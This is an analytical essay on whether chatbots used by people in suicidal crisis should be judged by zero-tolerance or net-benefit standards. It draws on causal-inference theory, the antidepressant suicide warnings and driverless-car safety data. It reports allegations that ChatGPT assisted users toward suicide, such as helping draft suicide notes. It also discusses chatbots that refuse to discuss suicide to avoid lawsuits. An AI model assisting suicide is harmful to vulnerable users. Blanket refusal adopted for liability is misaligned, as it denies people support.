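# Zero-Tolerance and Net-Benefit Standards for Chatbot Harms to Vulnerable Users

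## The two standards and the numbers each one needs

Many people turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for emotional support, some of them while thinking about suicide. Some families say that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death, and some users say that one kept them alive. Regulators, courts and companies disagree about how to judge such a product. Under a zero-tolerance standard, a product is unacceptable if it causes any serious harm of a given kind, whatever good it does. Under a net-benefit standard, a product is acceptable if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes, compared with a stated alternative. The choice of standard matters most for at-risk users, whose age, illness or present crisis makes serious harm from a conversation more likely.

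Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued about this in public in January 2026. Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, shared a post on X alleging that ChatGPT had caused nine deaths, five of them suicides, and wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, called the cases "tragic and complicated". He replied that "almost a billion people use it" and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states" (NDTV, 2026). He added that OpenAI has to protect those users while its safeguards still let everyone else benefit (TechRadar, *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users*, 2026). He also wrote of Tesla's driver-assistance system, "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot" (The Independent, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide*).

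Each man judged the other's product by a count of deaths and his own by what it does for people. Musk, for example, has defended Autopilot as a safety improvement, NDTV noted. A count of deaths depends heavily on how many people use the product. If two chatbots each cause one death per 50 million users, the one with a billion users causes 20 deaths and the one with 10 million most likely causes none, though both are equally dangerous to any one user. Musk's testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI has the same weakness. According to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026), he said that nobody had died by suicide because of Grok, but that people apparently had because of ChatGPT.

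A net-benefit judgement is also incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. Suppose that 15 of every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year with no chatbot, 12 with the present one, and 10 with a more careful version that the company could build. The present chatbot would then result in three fewer deaths than no chatbot and two more than the more careful version. A company defending its record will tend to prefer the first comparison, and a plaintiff arguing that the design was defective will prefer the second.

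### Three meanings of zero tolerance

People who call for zero tolerance may mean a rule about outcomes, behaviour, or the product as a whole. Under the outcome rule, no user may die because of the chatbot. Under the behaviour rule, the chatbot may never produce certain replies, such as one that encourages suicide. Under the product rule, the company must withdraw the chatbot after a single death.

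Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker and academic who specialises in suicide, separates behaviour from outcome in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). Freedenthal says chatbots should never give advice on how to die, goad a person to act, glamorise suicide or confirm someone's belief that life is not worth living. Even a chatbot that always responded safely would not prevent every suicide, just as human professionals do not. Almost 50,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, and one study that Freedenthal cites found that roughly 10% of people who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional within the previous week. At that rate, nearly 5,000 people a year die within a week of an appointment. Nobody proposes closing the profession because of these deaths, and the deaths alone do not show that the professionals did anything wrong.

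The behaviour rule has the large practical advantage that people can check whether a chatbot follows it. Testers can pose as users in distress, and reviewers can read real conversations and count the prohibited replies, without knowing what would have happened to anyone otherwise. Its weakness is that following the rule doesn't guarantee good outcomes. A company could reach a perfect score by having its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, and that chatbot might save fewer people than one that occasionally gave a prohibited reply. Freedenthal worries that a refusal can feel like rejection to someone who has just worked up the nerve to speak, and that treating the subject as forbidden encourages secrecy.

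Much also depends on which replies the rule prohibits. In October 2026 an interviewer from Vanity Fair asked Altman about the journalist Laura Reiley's 29-year-old daughter, who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026) reports the interviewer as saying that the chatbot never told her to end her life, but acted as her therapist and helped her with her suicide notes. Those conversations would break a rule that prohibits assistance as well as encouragement, but not one that prohibits only encouragement. Altman answered that some versions of this use are good and others "clearly" bad, which doesn't settle which replies to prohibit.

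Musk's advice to keep loved ones away from ChatGPT comes closest to the product rule, the most drastic of the three because it takes the chatbot away from everyone, including the people it helps. It is also the easiest to trigger, since one death is enough. By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits, 30 of them over its alleged role in a school shooting (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). These are allegations, as is the claim by teenager Adam Raine's parents that ChatGPT contributed to his death, but under the product rule a single finding against the company would be enough to withdraw the chatbot from every user.

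Someone can hold a strict rule about how chatbots behave and still judge deaths by comparison with the alternatives. Freedenthal takes roughly this position, and would rather people talk with ChatGPT than with nobody, provided OpenAI can train it not to encourage or assist suicide. Freedenthal also asks researchers to compare chatbots with human professionals instead of with perfection.

### The errors a regulator can make

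A regulator with incomplete evidence about a chatbot can allow it when it does more harm than good or block it when the reverse is true, and people die in both cases. Companies face a similar problem when they tighten or loosen a chatbot's safeguards. In the January exchange, Altman complained that Musk had attacked ChatGPT for being too restrictive and then for being too relaxed.

The precautionary principle is one way of choosing between these errors. It holds that a credible threat of serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a version of it for environmental damage in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle differs from zero tolerance because it concerns what to do while the evidence is missing. A regulator could restrict chatbots as a precaution today and lift the restriction after a good trial showed a net benefit. A regulator with zero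 tolerance for deaths would keep the restriction if the same trial showed that the chatbot had also caused a death. Critics of the precautionary principle reply that restriction carries its own risks.

Those risks are hard to see. When someone dies after using a chatbot, there may be a transcript, a grieving family, a lawyer and a news story. When a regulator blocks a chatbot that would have saved lives, no document connects the deaths it would have prevented with the decision. Even when a chatbot is on sale, nobody records the deaths it prevents. Speaking of Suicide quotes an anonymous user who credits ChatGPT with her survival and says stories like hers "never end up on the front page". By contrast, Freedenthal could count 11 suicides that public reports had linked to chatbots by December 2025, while stressing that a link does not prove cause.

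None of this shows that the unseen group is large. A user who says a chatbot saved her life is usually sincere, but neither she nor a bereaved family can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Freedenthal also mentions a viral hoax, written by ChatGPT, about ChatGPT saving a user from a heart attack. Some harm is hidden too, because a family that never opens the chat history will not sue, and its loss will not enter any public count of deaths linked to chatbots.

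### Four groups of users

Saying that a chatbot caused or prevented a death means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Each user would either survive or die with the chatbot, and either survive or die without it, so there are four possible groups of users.

| | Would die without the chatbot | Would live without the chatbot |
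|---|---|---|
| **Dies with the chatbot** | Dies either way | Death caused |
| **Lives with the chatbot** | Death prevented | Lives either way |

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins sorted people this way in a 1986 paper about exposures and disease. Their labels, which *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* repeats, were doomed, susceptible-causative, susceptible-preventive and immune. Researchers cannot tell which group a given person belongs to. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) describes this as a missing-data problem, because researchers can observe at most one of the two outcomes for each person. A user who died might have died anyway or might have lived without the conversation, and a user who lived might have been in no danger or might have died without it.

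The invented figures used earlier were 15 deaths per 100,000 users without the chatbot and 12 with it. Per 100,000 users, D is the number who die either way, P is the number of deaths the chatbot prevents, and C is the number it causes. The 15 deaths without the chatbot are therefore D + P, and the 12 deaths with it are D + C.

15 = D + P and 12 = D + C

P − C = 15 − 12 = 3, whatever the value of D

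The net effect is therefore three lives saved per 100,000 users, whatever the value of D. But D can be anything from 0 to 12, and the numbers of deaths caused and prevented depend on it. If D is 12, the chatbot caused no deaths and prevented 3. If D is 0, it caused all 12 of the deaths that occurred and prevented all 15 that would have occurred without it. Both cases, and every case between them, produce the same two totals.

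### What a perfect trial leaves unknown

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or go without it, so that the two groups are alike on average. A perfect trial with enough people would establish the figures 12 and 15, and so the net effect, which is the number a net-benefit standard needs. Zero tolerance for deaths depends on C, which the trial does not establish because no participant is in both groups.

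Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that even a well-run trial with unlimited data cannot determine the share of people a change harms, except in the unusual case where, for each kind of person, the outcome is certain either with the change or without it. In his example, an online experiment finds a 50% click rate for both versions of a page. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. He concludes that a change with an average effect of zero "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

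Researchers can add assumptions to get a value for C. If a chatbot can never make anyone worse off, then C is 0. If whether a person dies with the chatbot is independent of whether they would die without it, then almost nobody would die either way (about 0.002 people per 100,000 on these figures), and nearly all 12 deaths count as caused by the chatbot. The first assumption presupposes the answer, and the second is implausible because the same illnesses and losses put a person at risk with or without the chatbot. The true value of C presumably lies between these two results, but the trial does not show where. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes the assumptions that would settle such questions as strong and untestable.

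More detailed data can raise the lower end of the range. Suppose the 100,000 users consist of 10,000 minors and 90,000 adults. Among the minors, 2 would die without the chatbot and 5 die with it; among the adults, 13 would die without it and 7 die with it. The totals are still 15 and 12, but the chatbot must have caused at least 3 deaths among minors and prevented at least 6 among adults. A trial that reported results by age would show that this product fails zero tolerance for deaths even though it reduces total deaths. Those results would also help a supporter of the net-benefit standard, because keeping the chatbot for adults and withholding it from minors would bring total deaths down to 9. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) finds that four well-chosen groups are enough to reach the tightest possible limits.

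The top of the range hardly changes, however. Within each group, Kallus's formula sets the maximum number harmed at either the number who would have been fine without the product or the number who do badly with it, whichever is smaller. Nearly everyone in any ordinary group of users would have survived without the chatbot, so the smaller number is always the number who died. However finely researchers divide the users, the chatbot could still have caused all 12 deaths. So a trial can sometimes prove that a chatbot fails zero tolerance for deaths, but it can prove that the chatbot passes only if no user dies.

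Records of ordinary use can raise the lower limit further. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain a method that combines trial data with outcomes when people choose for themselves. Suppose 12 people per 100,000 die when everyone uses the chatbot, but only 10 die in a similar population whose members decide whether to use it. Then the chatbot must cause at least 2 of the 12 deaths, because having the abstainers use it too adds two deaths.

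How much C matters depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Let w be the number of prevented deaths needed to make up for one death caused. The product's score is then P − wC, which equals the net effect minus (w − 1) × C. When w is 1, the last term is zero and the trial's result is enough. When w is higher, the score also depends on C, which is unknown. With a net effect of 3 and up to 12 deaths caused, the score is certain to be at least zero only if w is 1.25 or less. If w is 2, the score could be anywhere from 3 down to −9. Zero tolerance corresponds to an infinite w. Someone with the moderate view that causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one therefore has nearly the same problem with the evidence as an absolutist.

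Medical statisticians have debated whether "first, do no harm" commits doctors to such a weighting. Some read the maxim as giving more weight to errors of commission, where the treatment kills, than to errors of omission, where the lack of treatment does. Sarvet and Stensrud call this the counterfactual notion of harm: a treatment harms a patient if that patient would have done better without it. They contrast it with an interventionist notion, in which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same known characteristics do worse with it on average. In the example above, the chatbot harms minors but not adults in the interventionist sense, though it may have killed as many as 7 adults in the counterfactual sense.

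Zero tolerance for deaths rests on the counterfactual notion of harm, and the net-benefit standard rests on the interventionist one. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medicine already works mostly by averages. A doctor who prescribes a treatment that trials have found no worse than the old one has met the standard of due care, even if some patients die who would have survived on the old one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his co-author Scott Mueller objected that a rational decision maker should not ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues that the counterfactual notion can also be inconsistent, because it can rank options in a circle, with A less harmful than B, B less harmful than C,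 and C less harmful than A.

In practice, even the net effect would be hard to measure. In a trial with 10,000 people on each side, rates of 15 and 12 per 100,000 would mean one or two deaths in each group, far too few to tell apart. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 2.35 million people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has enough users for that, but it would also have to find out who had died, which conversation records alone do not show. In the interview that TMZ reported, Altman was asked about sharing conversations with researchers and said that OpenAI should not release people's private data "in some of their hardest moments" without their consent.

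## Antidepressants and the suicide warning of 2004

Drug regulators have spent decades overseeing products that help most patients and harm a few, and their rules draw on both standards. A company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug works and is safe, which is the precautionary principle in legal form. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges safety by whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026) applies much the same test, and describes its job as ensuring that medicines are "acceptably safe" and that "the benefits justify any risks".

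A drug's maker carries the burden of proof largely because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave pregnant women for morning sickness around 1960. It worked, but it also caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and doctors recognised the pattern only once the drug was in wide use. In 1962 the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, in addition to an older requirement to show that it is safe. Szczesny argues in *Thalidomide and Mental Health AI Tools* that AI tools for mental health should also have to pass trials and win approval, because thalidomide too looked effective at first.

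Thalidomide is an easy case under either standard because relief from nausea cannot outweigh harm on that scale. Antidepressants for young people are a much harder case because depression can itself be fatal.

### The trials in children and teenagers

In May 2003 British regulators advised against giving the antidepressant paroxetine to anyone under 18. The FDA then collected reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the manufacturers' trials in young patients. The companies had classified these events inconsistently, so the FDA commissioned suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify them without knowing who had taken the drug, as Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry recount in *Duty to Warn* (2020).

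The pooled analysis covered 24 short trials with more than 4,400 patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo (Dawson and Pies, 2026, *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*). The estimated risk on the drug was 1.95 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

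Taken at face value, these rates mean the drugs caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour in at least 2 of every 100 young patients, and in as many as 4 if they also prevented some cases. A zero-tolerance standard for such episodes would have ended the prescriptions. In October 2004 the FDA instead ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind it can put on a drug's label. According to MDedge, the agency's analysts stressed that it had not ruled out any antidepressant for children and wanted prescribers to balance the risk against clinical need.

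The 4% figure and the absence of deaths are hard to generalize to ordinary patients, because most of the trials excluded people who were actively suicidal and the participants saw clinicians far more often than most patients do. Dawson and Pies also object to counting passing thoughts and serious attempts together, because suicidal thoughts are a poor guide to who will later die by suicide. Spielmans and colleagues answer that such thoughts do predict later attempts among adolescents, so a rise in them is worrying in itself. Both points can be true, since people who have suicidal thoughts can be more likely to attempt suicide even if most of them never do.

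The best comparison of benefits and risks comes from a 2007 meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of 27 paediatric trials, which NEJM Clinician summarised. Among young patients with depression, antidepressants raised the share who responded to treatment by 11 percentage points and the share with suicidal thoughts or behaviour by 1 point. About 11 more patients therefore improved for each additional patient who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The ratio was 40 to 1 for obsessive-compulsive disorder and about 53 to 1 for other anxiety disorders, so the balance of benefit to risk was much better for these conditions than for depression.

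*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* raises the question of how many children should benefit to justify harm to one more. Trials can provide this ratio but can't determine whether it is good enough. The FDA left that judgement to doctors and families, who could make it for each patient.

### Age and the adult trials

The FDA's advisers asked for a similar check in adults. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) pooled 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. Overall, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about 15% lower on an antidepressant than on a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients with psychiatric conditions, the results varied greatly by age. In the table, a figure above 1 means more cases on the drug, and the brackets show the 95% confidence interval.

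| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour (odds ratio) | Suicidal behaviour alone (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 0.87 (0.58 to 1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

The absolute differences were small. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports five extra cases per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24 and six fewer per 1,000 aged 65 and over. Only 8% of the participants were under 25, so their extra risk had little effect on the average. In May 2007 the FDA asked manufacturers to extend the boxed warning to young adults. The proposed text included a table of the risks by age so that readers could also see the benefit to older patients.

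Nobody knows for certain why age matters. In a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) suggest that the drugs can make some young people restless, irritable or disinhibited while their brains are still maturing, and that these changes, if unnoticed, can lead to suicidal thoughts. Goodman chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

Even this very large set of trials included only eight suicides, too few to show whether antidepressants cause or prevent such deaths. The estimated odds of suicide were 2.13 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 10.99, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of more than half to a roughly elevenfold increase. The trials were also short, averaging about eight weeks of observation per person.

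### What doctors did after the warning

The FDA wanted doctors to closely monitor young patients who were starting an antidepressant or changing their dose. Goodman and Storch write that the agency did not intend to discourage appropriate prescribing. Doctors appear to have prescribed fewer antidepressants without monitoring patients more closely.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring of young patients, and it found no increase. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* reports that fewer than 5% of young patients received the recommended monitoring either before or after the warning, while seven studies found that antidepressant treatment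 fell by 20% to 50%. The Hospitalist reports that primary care doctors also diagnosed 44% fewer cases of depression in children.

The most detailed figures come from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*. They used records from 11 US health plans covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. They ran an interrupted time series analysis, which projects the trend from before the warnings forward as a counterfactual and compares it with what happened.

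In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was below the projection by 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults, and 14.5% among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the FDA had never warned about. Lu and colleagues could not count suicide attempts directly, so they counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychiatric drugs. These poisonings were above the projection by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults, or roughly 77 extra cases in total. They did not change significantly among older adults, and suicide deaths did not change in any age group.

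### The dispute over deaths

The claim that the warning caused deaths goes back to a 2007 paper by Robert Gibbons and colleagues. They reported that US youth suicides rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest annual increase since 1979. In the Netherlands, youth suicides rose by 49% between 2003 and 2005 while antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell by 22%.

Spielmans and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Gibbons's team ran no statistical test on the American figures, and the boxed warning came only in October 2004, too late to explain a rise over the whole year (though the FDA's first advisories and the news coverage of them had begun in 2003). The Dutch increase was from 34 deaths to 51, and numbers that small fluctuate from year to year. Gibbons's team also forecast 44 more suicides among American children under 15 in 2005 than in 2003, but that increase did not happen.

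Lu's study has a better design, but it depends on poisonings being a good stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cited a study in which about 80% of such poisonings in British Columbia were suicide attempts, but they left out its US figure of 67%. The measure also misses most attempts. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that a recent rise in unintentional poisoning by stimulants might explain the result. When Lu and colleagues widened the measure to poisoning by any drug, the increase shrank to 14% among adolescents and disappeared among young adults.

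A less persuasive objection, from Spielmans and colleagues, is that antidepressant use among adolescents changed by less than one percentage point. That change still meant that, per 100,000 adolescents, about 700 fewer were on the drugs, alongside 2 more poisonings, or one extra poisoning for every 350 who went without. That rate is plausible among teenagers with untreated depression.

Defenders of the time-series studies reply that their method already removes gradual social trends, and that any rival cause must have begun at about the same time as the warnings and affected the young more than the old. Soumerai, quoted by the HMP Global Learning Network, calls the evidence "overwhelming" after more than 15 years of such studies and says the warnings may now do more harm than good. The critics' own population studies are no stronger. The critics cite Swedish data in which higher antidepressant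 sales were associated with fewer suicides, but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for unemployment and alcohol sales. Among people up to 25, higher sales were associated with more suicides, but that may be only because doctors prescribe antidepressants to people who are already ill.

Suicide deaths are too rare for most of these data to show whether the warning affected them. Lu's study recorded roughly three to nine adolescent suicides a quarter, so the warning could have added or prevented several deaths a year without a detectable change. Soumerai's review, drawing on other studies, does report marked increases in deaths. Arora and Prasad (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, make the strongest claim, attributing the excess deaths of 2,365 children and 3,593 young adults to the warning. They also note that the suicide rate among 10- to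 14-year-olds has tripled since the early 2000s. That long rise is poor evidence that the warning caused deaths, because prescribing didn't stay down. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that prescribing in Britain and the Netherlands fell only temporarily after each round of warnings, and that use of the main class of antidepressants doubled over the decade.

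The trials and the time series can both be right. Antidepressants could raise suicidal thoughts in young patients, and the warning could still leave some of them worse off, because it reduced more than drug use. Young people also received fewer diagnoses and saw doctors less often, and earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite found no increase in psychotherapy to replace the prescriptions. The loss of care is well documented and a rise in suicide attempts is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the warning caused deaths.

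### Warnings in 2026

The FDA has kept the boxed warning on antidepressants. Arora and Prasad asked it to move the information to a less prominent part of the label. They argued that the trial results had never reached statistical significance, but the results of the paediatric analysis had. In its written reply, the agency said that doctors often misunderstand the purpose of the box. If a patient becomes suicidal soon after starting treatment, a doctor may assume that the drug has not worked yet and raise the dose, when the drug may be the cause.

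The agency does drop warnings that the evidence doesn't support. In January 2026 it asked the makers of the weight-loss drugs Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove language about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, Bloomberg Law reported in *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026). The agency had found no added risk in 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims, according to epocrates' *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (2026). Trials of antidepressants in young people, however, do suggest an added risk.

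Britain strengthened its warnings in October 2026. The MHRA is adding a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts to the leaflets inside antidepressant packs, and it expects a patient card in or on each box. It said that the benefits outweigh the risks for the vast majority of patients and that it did not aim to discourage use, which the FDA had also hoped to avoid in 2004.

### From drugs to chatbots

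A warning about chatbots could do similar harm. Its effect would depend on where users went instead, and after 2004 many young people who might have taken an antidepressant seem to have received no other treatment. Telling a teenager to see a professional helps only if the teenager can and will see one. Arora and Prasad blame the fall in diagnoses partly on doctors' fear of lawsuits. A doctor who prescribed could be sued, while one who didn't could cite the warning as a defense. A chatbot company that fears lawsuits has a comparable reason to make its product refuse to discuss suicide, whether or not refusal helps the user.

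Like antidepressants, a chatbot could harm young users while helping older ones, and the age separating the two groups might not be 18. The added risk from antidepressants continued into the early twenties. Nobody has shown that chatbots follow the same pattern, but if they do, a rule that protects only minors would leave out many of the people at risk.

Other parts of the drug system have no counterpart for chatbots. The FDA could compare 4% with 2% because companies had randomly assigned thousands of young patients to a drug or a placebo. General-purpose chatbots reached the public without such trials (the FDA's 2025 meeting on AI mental-health devices concerned a narrower group of products). A drug trial stays relevant for years because the tablet and the dose stay the same. A company can change a chatbot overnight, and even an unchanged one replies differently to each user, so a good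 trial result may not apply to the version people use a year later.

Antidepressants are also prescribed by a clinician, who can judge whether the drug suits a particular patient and can follow up. The boxed warning is written mainly for that clinician. Most people who use a chatbot have no one in this role, so the only person who reads a warning may be someone in crisis.

Regulators also monitor drugs after they go on sale. In Britain, patients and doctors can report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme. The FDA runs a similar system and requires manufacturers to submit the serious reports they receive. Reports linking antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour rose in both countries before the warnings, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*. Such reports can alert regulators to a problem but cannot measure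 it, because many harms go unreported, news coverage prompts more reports, and the reports alone do not show how many patients took the drug without trouble. Even with these limits, these reporting systems are more systematic than anything that exists for chatbots.

A regulator also needs access to the original records, because companies can describe harm in misleading ways. The published article on Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, listed five suicidal events among patients on the drug, mostly under the label "emotional lability". The FDA counted eight. Spielmans and colleagues report that independent researchers who later gained access to the individual case files counted ten. For a chatbot, the equivalent records are the users' conversations, which the company holds.

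## Driverless cars and the comparison with human drivers

A regulator can compare a driverless car with a human driver, who would usually make the same trip if the driverless car did not. This gives the net-benefit standard a clear baseline, which researchers have used to estimate how many additional deaths an overly strict rule would cause.

### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They compared letting companies sell automated cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

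*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for estimating road deaths in each future year. The model multiplies the miles people drive by the human death rate, multiplies the miles automated cars drive by the death rate for those cars, and adds the results. It then compares the total with the deaths expected if nobody had automated cars. Users supply the assumptions, such as how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, and whether people travel more because of them.

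RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures it examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. Overall, the report found that the permissive policy of introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions, and in the short term under nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes this finding.

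Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that were 10% safer and did a tenth of the driving would save about 370 lives a year, while cars that were 90% safer and did four-fifths of the driving would save about 26,600. Early sales matter in the model because buyers take decades to switch and cars improve faster when they cover more miles.

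The second reason now looks weaker. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and its cars have covered less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. A company can evidently make a car much safer than the average driver before selling it widely, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. The first reason still holds, because more people would die every year if a car that safe were kept off the road.

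Kalra also saw a danger in moving too early. She told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and that the right standard probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle start-up when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.

### Vision Zero and the legal standards

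Sweden's parliament adopted a policy called Vision Zero in 1997. Under it, no death or serious injury on the roads is acceptable, whatever the gain in speed or convenience. If products had to meet this standard to be allowed, every car would be banned, including those that people drive. Sweden applied it to road design, putting cable barriers between opposing lanes, replacing junctions with roundabouts, and lowering speed limits where cars mix with pedestrians. Roundabouts can increase minor collisions, which is acceptable under Vision Zero as long as fewer people die. Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 a year in the early 2020s, though they also fell in much of Europe over the same period.

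Vision Zero therefore sets a strict goal but allows products that don't yet meet it. Officials treat each death as a fault in the system that they have to fix, and they keep the road open while they fix it. So Waymo can endorse Vision Zero and also cite RAND's argument against waiting for driverless cars to be perfect.

A German government ethics commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, combined the two ideas in 2017. It set the prevention of all harm as the aim, but said the state could license automated cars if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It called this a positive balance of risks. Engineers usually take the phrase to mean a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). The paper also mentions stricter possibilities, such as comparing the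 car only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no losses for which the car is at fault.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter comparison. Under the Act, the government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The average driver is a much easier standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report in *Driving to Safety* that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If drinking caused all of those crashes and drunk drivers covered few of the miles, a sober driver's death rate would be about 59% of the average. A car 10% safer than average would then be about one and a half times as deadly as a sober driver.

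Both comparisons can hide who bears the risk. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, for example, may never have ridden in one. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that being safer than a human driver on balance is not enough, partly because a car might protect some people by endangering others. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that cannot be answered from a total, such as whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, know about it and had any say in it.

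### The rule of three

To apply any of these standards, regulators need to know how safe the car is, which is hard to establish for events as rare as deaths. In the simplest case, where an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n for its true rate.

The rule follows from the chance that a car drives n miles without killing anyone. If the car has a probability p of killing someone in any given mile, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%.

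e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. They also calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

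One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough driving to record roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could never prove the cars safe before people used them, and that regulators should plan to adjust their rules as evidence came in. Requiring proof of a lower death rate before launch would therefore effectively ban the cars.

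### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
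|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

At these rates, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, so Waymo does not seem to be protecting its passengers at other people's expense.

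The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of crashes with any reported injury, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate of these crashes would still be about 74% lower.

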